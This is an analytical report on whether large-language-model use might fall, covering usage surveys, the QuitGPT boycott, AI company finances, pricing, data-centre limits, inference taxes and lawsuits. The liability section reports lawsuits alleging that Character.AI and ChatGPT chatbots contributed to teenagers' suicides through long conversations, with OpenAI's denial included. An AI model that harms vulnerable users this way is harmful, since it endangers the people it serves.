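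Chatbot use kept growing into the autumn. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September, up 37% from a year earlier. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), citing figures from an OpenAI executive, reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, 200 million more than two months earlier.

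Most of these numbers are estimates, and none is a count of distinct people. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude appears in both totals. But double counting can't easily explain a doubling of hours, since an hour spent in one app isn't also spent in another.

Downloads are a worse measure of use than hours because people usually install an app once. Downloads of AI apps in Asia fell by 3.3% in the first quarter of 2026, the first decline there, mainly because of China and India. Many people in China probably have the apps already. A backlash is an unlikely explanation because opinion there is so favourable.

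### Reports of declining use

One widely quoted survey suggests that people have started to lose interest in chatbots. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports that, in a survey of 1,008 people by its parent company, Future, the share using chatbots several times a day fell from about 20% to 14% in a year, a relative fall of 31%. The share who never use them rose from about 24% to 30%.

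Future's sample mixed readers of its own publications, many of which are about technology, with other people. Among readers, 21% were heavy users, about twice the rate among non-readers. If last year's survey included a larger share of readers, some of the fall would reflect a change in who answered. But at this year's rates, more than nine in ten people in last year's survey would have had to be readers to produce a figure of 20%, so a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

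Other answers in the same survey don't suggest a growing rejection of AI. The share of people who gave philosophical opposition as a reason for avoiding it fell from about 13% to 10%, and the share who said they were happy without it fell from about 35% to 29%. Future had added new reasons to the list, such as a preference for human interaction, and some respondents may have chosen those instead.

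Other surveys' results differ from Future's and from each other, partly because the surveys define use differently. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 52% of American adults used LLMs by early 2025, more than Pew found a year later. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 56% had no recent experience of AI.

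| Survey | What counts as use | Users | Use daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie, early 2025 | Uses an LLM | 52% | Not given |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot | 49% | 24% |
| Rutgers | Has ever used a major AI tool | 72% | 27% |
| Fortune, 2026 | Recent experience of AI | 44% | Not given |
| TechRadar | Uses a chatbot at all | 70% | 31% |

The estimates of daily use are fairly close, at 24% to 31%, while those of total use range from 44% to 72%. Someone who tried a chatbot twice may or may not count as a user, depending on the question, but almost any wording would identify the same people as daily users. Comparing two different surveys is therefore a risky way to infer a rise or fall in use.

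Pew drew its sample at random from postal addresses and surveyed five times as many people as Future did, so its results deserve more weight. Pew found that ChatGPT use rose from 34% of adults in 2025 to 44% in 2026, though its question wording also changed. Future may still have found a real decline among some of the people it surveys. Such a decline could be missing from global records, because growth in India would outweigh a fall in Britain.

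Weinberg believes that AI use barely changed over six months to a year, and that many people hold back from using it because of their concerns. His company competes with Google and presents itself as the private alternative, so he benefits if people are wary of AI. The number of users could also stay flat while the hours they spend using AI rise steeply.

Evidence about workplaces is just as mixed. WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, says that 80% of workers at large companies avoid or reject AI tools, according to Fortune. Another Fortune article (2026) describes a Gallup poll in which about three in ten American employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, and another two in ten used it less often. The two findings could both be right if WalkMe counted everyone who had avoided a tool even once, but then its figure is little evidence of how many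 people have stopped using AI.

Official figures show business use rising. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that about 20% of firms in its member states used AI in 2025, up from about 14% in 2024. The best-known sign of a decline came from the US Census Bureau's regular survey, in which use among firms with more than 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025. The bureau later broadened its question from whether firms used AI to help produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function. The figures jumped after the change, so they can't show whether the decline lasted.

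S&P Global found in 2025 that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% the year before. But a bank that cancels a failed customer-service bot may still buy chatbot subscriptions for its staff, and companies that start more projects will also cancel more.

### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest organised attempt to get people to stop using a chatbot, began early in 2026. It urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app. Its founders were angry that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had donated millions of dollars to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Donald Trump. They also objected to US immigration authorities using OpenAI's technology. By February, the campaign claimed 700,000 people had committed to the boycott, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026).

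The QuitGPT campaign gained far more attention at the end of that month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon and Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by the whistleblower charity Psst.org, QuitGPT's organisers demand that OpenAI's executives stop funding Trump and the industry's political groups, and that the company refuse the same two military uses. They also say "we are not an anti-AI movement", and the campaign directs people to Gemini, Claude and open-source models.

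The organisers later claimed 4.5 million supporters and over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions, which nobody has verified. These totals are hard to interpret because a supporter need not have cancelled anything. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that an earlier count of 1.5 million included people who had shared a boycott message or registered on the website. Even 200,000 cancellations would be only about 0.4% of ChatGPT's roughly 50 million paying subscribers, a number given by Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*

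Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports Sensor Tower's finding that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT mobile app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. That increase was from a small base. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, a 295% rise means that about four do. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States were down by only 2% on the previous week. Visits to its website fell further, by 17%.

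Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March more Americans downloaded it than ChatGPT for the first time. Its daily American users grew by about 27% over three days. But ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience was then 60 times as large as Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, Claude's gain equalled less than a quarter of ChatGPT's 2% loss. The other users who left ChatGPT may have moved to other chatbots or stopped using chatbots for a few days.

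Over a longer period, the figures look much more like substitution, as would be expected from a campaign that sends people from one chatbot to another. By late May, ChatGPT's share of the global market had fallen to 46.4%, while Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Hours of use kept rising.

The boycott did not cause most of this shift, which started earlier. Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of the American app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Over that year, Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and the share of Elon Musk's Grok rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Claude also gained for reasons besides the boycott. Anthropic had released new models and a feature that let people bring over their history from other chatbots, and its dispute with the Pentagon brought it publicity. Similarweb, which tracks internet traffic, cautioned that factors other than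 the dispute may have contributed.

Market shares also don't show what individual users did. A rival can gain share by attracting people who had never used a chatbot, or who use it alongside ChatGPT. The Daily Star's *ChatGPT reaches 1 billion monthly active users, data shows* (2026) reports that Americans who installed Claude early in 2026 spent only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later. Most of them had added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. *Three Strategic Bets on AI’s Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the whole market grew around each major model launch, with little sign that models took users from each other.

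The size of ChatGPT's loss depends on the measure. Sensor Tower put its market share at 46.4% in May, while Graphite found that it received more than 81% of visits to six chatbots in September. People who have several apps seem to open ChatGPT most often. To measure the boycott, researchers would need to track the use of every chatbot for several months, both by people who pledged to quit and by similar people who didn't.

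QuitGPT's organisers follow the historian Rutger Bregman's rule that boycotts work best when they are narrow and easy. Leaving ChatGPT is easy because the alternatives are nearly as good, but people who switch to them are still using LLMs, so total use barely changes. A boycott of all LLMs would be much harder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed one on 9 September 2026 in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that the companies admit they are taking enormous risks without the public's consent. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users over roughly the next two months.

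### AI that people don't choose

Anyone who joined Marcus's boycott would find it hard to keep up. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that people can cancel ChatGPT and delete AI apps, but that AI also runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. The summaries at the top of search results use LLMs, but not all of this AI does, since banks and map companies used other kinds long before ChatGPT. In the British survey by Devlin and colleagues, most people thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

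In Pew's survey, 60% of American adults said they read AI search summaries, and another 10% weren't sure. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read text from an LLM without using a chatbot. If those people count as users, a clear majority of Americans use LLMs, including some who think they have opted out.

Office software works in a similar way. In 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its standard home subscriptions and raised the price. Australia's competition regulator sued that October, alleging that Microsoft had misled roughly 2.7 million customers by not telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Counting chatbot users understates LLM use, but counting subscriptions would overstate it, because those customers were paying for an LLM whether or not they ever opened it.

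Social disapproval has little effect on the use of built-in AI, because nobody thinks less of a person for searching the web. That use depends much more on the supplier's decisions. A person who dislikes search summaries can scroll past them, but the search engine has already paid to run the model. If the summaries cost more than they earned, Google could turn them off for everyone, which would end a great deal of LLM use without any user deciding to stop.

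## Prices, investment and limits on data centres

Some critics expect cost to end far more uses of LLMs than search summaries. They think investors have been covering much of the cost of LLMs, and that use will fall once customers have to pay it themselves. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, has argued this in the most detail.

### The case that prices are too low

Zitron, in *The Subprime AI Crisis Is Here*, describes how money moves through the AI industry. Banks and private lenders finance data centres, which rent computing power to AI companies. Venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies invest in the AI companies, which lets them pay more in rent than they earn from customers. Start-ups buy access to the models and resell it, usually for a flat monthly fee that doesn't cover the cost of serving heavy users. Zitron compares these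 fees to the low introductory rates on American mortgages before 2008, which led people to buy houses they couldn't afford.

Suppliers measure use in tokens, each about three-quarters of a word. A subscriber who asks a chatbot an occasional question may pay the same $20 a month as one who has it rewrite software for hours. Zitron writes in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense* that subscribers have been able to use $8 to $13.50 worth of tokens for every dollar they pay.

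His best example is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In early 2023 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, charged individuals $10 a month for it and reportedly lost more than $20 a month on the average user. GitHub announced that from June 2026 a subscription would include only tokens worth the subscription price, and conceded that it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost". One user calculated that a single request had used about $11 of tokens, when the old plan allowed 300 requests a month.

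Businesses have had similar surprises. Zitron reports that Uber spent its 2026 AI budget within a few months. In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron (2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who sees no financial payoff from AI at large American companies outside the technology industry and says they have begun to treat tokens as a cost to cut.

The $8 figure overstates the subsidy, though, because it values tokens at the price suppliers charge rather than the cost of producing them. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 has a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service) above 70%. At a 70% margin, tokens priced at $8 cost $2.40 to produce.

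The supplier still loses money on that subscriber but may not lose money on subscribers as a group. Suppose ten people each pay $20. One uses tokens that would sell for $160, and the other nine each use tokens that would sell for $20. Together the tokens would sell for $340 and cost $102 to produce, so the supplier keeps $98 of the $200 it receives.

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, with subscriptions a minor part. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) says the subsidy is at the bottom of the market, where prices are below the cost of serving customers and private lenders fund the difference.

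### What the accounts show

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings give the clearest view so far of an AI company's finances. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue from July to September was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than it does under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion expense for matching its employees' charitable donations.

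Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that for each dollar Anthropic spent on computing, including training, it earned about 40 cents in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts the figure for the third quarter at $1.72.

OpenAI loses far more. Its third-quarter figures below are from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, and the others are from Huxiu, a Chinese business news site.

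| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Operating result, April to June | Loss of $12.3 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, July to September | Loss of about $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Spending commitments | About $665 billion for computing by 2030 | $895 billion, mostly for computing |

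Dina reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It is planning on revenue tripling next year. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, a fifth below the company's target. Insiders blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

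The number of paying customers kept growing, though. According to Huxiu, OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, about twice as many as at the time of the QuitGPT boycott. Some customers may have paid less or moved their spending to Anthropic or Google.

Investors have become more selective. Zitron, who has long predicted that the boom will end "when the money runs out", describes in *Running Dry* (2026) how OpenAI sought $30 billion in the autumn and had raised $11 billion by early November, at a lower valuation than it wanted. Weeks later, however, Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in the largest share sale on record.

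Anthropic's weak point is its spending commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. The non-cancellable part equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that another $150–175 billion of likely computing payments falls outside the stated commitments. Zitron is right that past profits are weak evidence about a company with such obligations. If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could go bankrupt even if it made money on every request.

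### Training is a different cost from inference

A company pays to train a model before selling access to it, and can't recover that money by switching the model off. It also pays for inference with every request. The company, or whoever buys its models after a bankruptcy, therefore has a reason to keep a service running as long as revenue from customers covers the cost of inference and maintenance staff.

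Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training. By this estimate, revenue exceeded the cost of inference by $1.8 billion, which was not enough to cover training.

OpenAI's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 look similar. According to Huxiu, it had revenue of $5.7 billion, of which about $2.2 billion was left after the direct costs of its services. It spent $8.6 billion on research and development, and its operating loss was $9.3 billion. Without the research and development spending, the loss would have been about $0.7 billion, which a small price rise or a round of job cuts might have removed.

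Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* also concludes that running models probably earns a decent gross margin, though OpenAI loses money after its other costs, including a share of revenue it owes Microsoft. Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that a burst bubble won't end the business because "AI inference is obviously profitable".

Zitron disputes this, reporting that OpenAI had $4.3 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $8.67 billion on inference. His revenue figure is hard to reconcile with later accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives $13.07 billion for the whole year. If both figures were right, OpenAI's revenue would have fallen from $8.8 billion in the last three months of 2025 to $5.7 billion in the next three. But "obviously" is also too strong, since a company's gross margin depends partly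 on whether it counts the cost of serving free users.

Training new models may still help a company keep its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. A company that stopped training while its rivals continued would probably lose most of its business within a year or two. If every company stopped, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and most would presumably keep using the models they had.

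### How fast prices fall and what buyers do

The best models remain expensive, but the price of any given level of ability drops quickly. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites Epoch AI's estimate of a median fall of 50-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10 today would cost 20 cents in a year. The rate varies by task, from about ninefold to 900-fold a year in Epoch AI's original analysis.

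Zitron objects that newer models "reason" at length before they answer, so they use many more tokens and can cost more per task even when each token is cheaper. Comparing the cost of whole tasks avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, did so in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Muse Ember scored 36 on the firm's index of ability, compared with 44 for Meta's larger Muse Wonder, and cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Users save a great deal if they are content with last year's ability, but may save nothing if they always want the newest model.

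Good evidence on how demand responds to price is scarce. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its revenue rose by more than $5 billion because customers used much more. OpenAI cut the prices of two models by 20% and 80% in late July, and its revenue grew by almost half that quarter. Both companies were also releasing better models, so nobody can tell how much of the growth came from lower prices.

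*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by the economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues, estimates that a 10% cut in a model's price raises its use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Some of those extra requests must come from people who would otherwise have used another model, so a price change that affected every model would probably change total use by less.

Falling prices also shorten the effect of a price rise. If the price of a task falls 50-fold a year, doubling it only returns it to its level about two months earlier, or about four months earlier if the yearly fall is ninefold. But investors pay for much of the research that makes models cheaper, so prices would probably fall more slowly after a crash.

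### The limit that open-weight models set

Dubach reports that Qwen 3.5-35B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Claude, and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Any hosting company can offer such a model without paying to train it, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it.

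This restrains the suppliers of closed models most on easy tasks. Activant Capital, an investment firm, found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, open-weight models process the most tokens but closed models receive most of the money. Customers evidently pay a large premium for the best model when a task is hard or mistakes are expensive, and choose a cheap one for the rest.

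Open-weight models make it harder for companies like OpenAI to earn back what they spend on training, which increases the risk that these companies fail. Open-weight models also make it less likely that the use of language models would fall if these companies failed.

### If prices rose to full cost

OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $23.5 billion and its revenue was $10 billion. To cover those costs, including research, it would have had to charge about 2.3 times as much without losing any customers. Anthropic would have needed a price rise of only about 3%. OpenAI couldn't raise its prices that far alone, because its customers would leave for Anthropic, Google or an open-weight model.

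Free users would be affected first. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than nine in ten pay nothing. Huxiu puts OpenAI's advertising revenue at $3 billion a year, or about $2.70 for each free user. If serving them costs more than that, OpenAI could show them more advertisements, move them to a cheaper model or limit how many questions they can ask. Many would probably ask fewer questions, but few would need to stop completely.

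Heavy users on flat fees would be next, especially those who leave agents running for hours. Some would switch to cheaper models, as GitHub's customers now have a reason to do.

Professional use would mostly survive higher prices. Anthropic tells customers that its coding tool costs an average of $150–250 a month per developer, according to guidance quoted by Zitron. Even at $500 a month, the tool would cost less than 5% of a typical American programmer's salary, so it would only have to save about two hours a week to cover its cost. Companies that find no such saving, like those Slok describes, would cut back sooner.

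### If investment collapsed

A collapse in investment would affect training first, because investors pay for most of it. OpenAI would have to cut its research drastically, find a buyer or close. Anthropic could continue for longer. It had $131 billion on hand even before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Start-ups that resell tokens at a loss would have to raise their prices or shut down.

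Google, Microsoft and Meta can use money from their other businesses to pay for chatbots, but they are spending heavily too. The State of AI puts capital spending by the largest cloud companies at roughly $725 billion in 2026, up 77% in a year, and cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that these companies' commitments are growing faster than their earnings.

Earlier crashes ruined investors without reducing use for long. British railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850. Over the same five years, the network grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000, and passenger numbers roughly doubled. In the American crash of 1893, courts appointed receivers to run bankrupt railways that held about a quarter of the country's track. The trains mostly kept running, because a working railway was worth more to creditors than idle track.

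In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq share index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had spent more than $10 billion on fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt, and an Asian company bought a majority of it for $250 million. The new owner could charge low prices and still profit because it had paid so little for the network. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. Many websites closed, but people moved to others. The chatbot company Character.AI also went bankrupt, and its buyer plans to keep the service running.

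AI chips have less lasting value than railway track or cable. The State of AI notes that cloud companies write them off over five or six years, and the chips need a lot of electricity to run. Cheap second-hand chips might therefore support inference for several years rather than decades.

That would still be a large supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. Customers would have to pay enough to replace the chips when they wore out, but not to cover the far larger sums that companies now spend on training.

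Investors' losses would therefore probably slow the growth of LLM use and end some free and experimental services. Total use could fall for a year or two, particularly if the crash caused a recession and businesses cut spending generally.

### If governments taxed inference

No country appears to tax inference specifically. A government could charge a fixed amount per token, such as $5 per million tokens, or a percentage of the price. The two taxes would fall on different uses.

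| Hypothetical use | Tokens | Tax | Value of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-word article written to attract advertising | 1,300 | 0.7 cents | 0.3 cents of advertising |
| A question from a free user who asks ten a week | 2,000 | 1 cent | 0.5 cents of advertising |
| A draft report | 50,000 | 25 cents | $20 of labour |
| A long coding task | 2 million | $10 | $60 of labour |

The tax would make the bulk articles unprofitable. Free chatbots would also be hard to sustain unless their advertising revenue doubled or more people paid. The two professional uses would continue.

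A fixed tax raises the price of cheap models by the largest proportion. A tax of $5 per million input tokens would double the price of Opus 4.7, from $5 to $10, but raise the price of the Qwen model 51-fold, from $0.10 to $5.10. A 100% tax on the price would double both, and an article that costs 0.1 cents to write would then cost 0.2 cents and still make money. Falling prices would also soon cancel out a percentage tax, whereas a fixed tax would stay the same and could become most of what a customer pays.

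Suppliers already count tokens to bill their customers, so a government could collect a fixed tax per token from a few large companies fairly easily. Collecting it from foreign websites would be harder, and the tax would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A tax of $5 per million tokens would give people who generate text in bulk a strong reason to buy a graphics card. Taxing the chips would reach some of these users, but it would also raise the price of cards for scientists and gamers.

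### Limits on data centres

Opponents of AI have had more success limiting data centres than limiting the use of AI. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on data centre construction. New York state paused construction for one year in July 2026, and legislators in several other states have proposed pauses.

Such measures are popular. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. Pew found that 49% use chatbots, so presumably at least a fifth of Americans use them and would also oppose a data centre nearby. Many opponents are worried about electricity bills, water and noise, and would be satisfied if the company built somewhere else.

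When one jurisdiction blocks a data centre, companies often build in another, because a data centre can serve people hundreds of miles away. After Tucson's city council rejected the Amazon-affiliated project in August 2025, the developer pursued it on the same site, outside the city limits, with a different cooling system. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. People there did not have to use fewer online services, and a large industry grew up across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor.

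In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, even though the grid operator has largely refused to connect new ones around Dublin since about 2021. The share kept rising because existing centres expanded and others already had contracts.

Totals for blocked projects can overstate the effect of local opposition. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of these projects might not have gone ahead even without opposition. Zitron calculates that developers have begun building only about 5 of the more than 200 gigawatts of data centres they have announced worldwide.

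If enough places refused data centres at once, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive. Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of the effects. According to Sacra, the company spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing, about half of its total computing costs. Its customers still paid lower prices than before, so the shortage reduced Anthropic's profits rather than customers' use of its models. A worse shortage would eventually affect customers, and the company could then raise prices, limit free and low-value use, or use fewer chips for training.

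A one-year pause in one state is too small and too short to have this effect. A national pause would have a larger effect, because American companies would have to wait or build abroad, where power, chips and permits may also be scarce. Even then, existing data centres would keep running, and their use could keep growing as long as companies could replace old chips with new ones that did more work with the same electricity.

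## Lawsuits, insurance, professional rules and public purchasing

Liability is more selective than a national pause on data centres, which would raise the cost of even harmless LLM use. A company pays only when someone suffers harm and has a strong enough case to win or force a settlement, so liability can make one dangerous use unprofitable while barely affecting the rest of the business.

### Who pays for the harm

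An injured person may sue the developer that built the model, the deployer that offered it to the public or the user who relied on its output. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT.

| Defendant | Typical claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, copyright infringement | In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI |
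| Deployer | Negligent misstatement, deceptive marketing | In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 because its website's chatbot had misstated its refund rules |
| User | Professional misconduct, negligence | In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented |

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict product liability requires only proof that a defective product caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove after a suicide, which usually has several causes.

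A supplier can pass the expected cost of lawsuits on to its customers. Suppose a chatbot company with 20 million users loses ten suits a year and pays $10 million in each. That comes to $5 per user a year, or 42 cents a month, and few subscribers would leave over a price rise that small. The largest cigarette makers raised their prices by 45 cents a pack in November 1998, when they settled with 46 American states. Their payments to the states depended on how many cigarettes they sold, so the settlement worked much like a tax.

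Changing the product can be cheaper than paying damages. Suppose two million of the company's 20 million users are minors, who account for $80 million of the damages and bring in $20 of revenue each. If the company bars them, it loses $40 million of revenue but avoids $80 million in damages. It also loses a tenth of its users, but the product stays the same for adults.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters and imitations of celebrities, comes closest to being a chatbot company ruined by lawsuits. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recounts that Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its two founders and its financial backer, Google, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's chatbots.

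In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product and declined, at that stage, to rule that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

The company had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 within a month. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) links the decision to the lawsuits and to growing pressure from lawmakers. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation.

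The Kentucky Attorney General, who sued the company in January 2026, objects that the restriction left minors with other features, including one called Stories. Dozens of states add, in a court filing summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), that the restriction affects only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and that a new owner could drop it. By March 2025 Americans had created more than 21.6 million accounts, about 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. Removing those would have cut accounts by about a tenth, though many children had probably lied about their age. Nobody has published figures on how much less time minors spent on Character.AI after the restriction, or how many moved to another chatbot.

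Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debts and blamed high development costs.

Computing costs appear to have hurt Character.AI more than lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even at that peak and with no legal bills, it would have lost about $4 million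 a month. It was actually losing $8–9 million a month, and legal costs made up an unknown part of the difference. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company itself considered the business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

Lawsuits may also have hurt the company indirectly. It had been very popular with children, so it probably lost some of its keenest users when it barred them. The threat of large damages may have deterred investors who would otherwise have covered its losses, as OpenAI's investors do.

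Character.ai warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC has since won the bankruptcy auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports 21 million user accounts. The buyer plans to keep the service running and preserve adults' characters and chat histories, but it will not receive the accounts of under-18s. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court must still approve the sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

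Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, so the buyer is getting the service very cheaply. The low price doesn't make the service profitable, because computing alone cost about $7 million a month in 2026. The new owner will have to run smaller models, earn more from users or find investors willing to cover the losses.

Even if Character.AI had closed, its users would have had plenty of alternatives. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps took in $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the total for the same quarter of 2023.

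A court could go further and stop the transfer of the models. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wants the sale paused until the court knows whether the company built its models on data it had no right to collect. There is a precedent for destroying models on such grounds. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures. But Character.AI had cut costs by adapting open-weight models, and a company that lost its adapted versions could download the originals and start again.

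### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more lawsuits than Character.AI did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

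In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits in the California courts, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits over suicide and other harm. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that the families' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. The families were still in court on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

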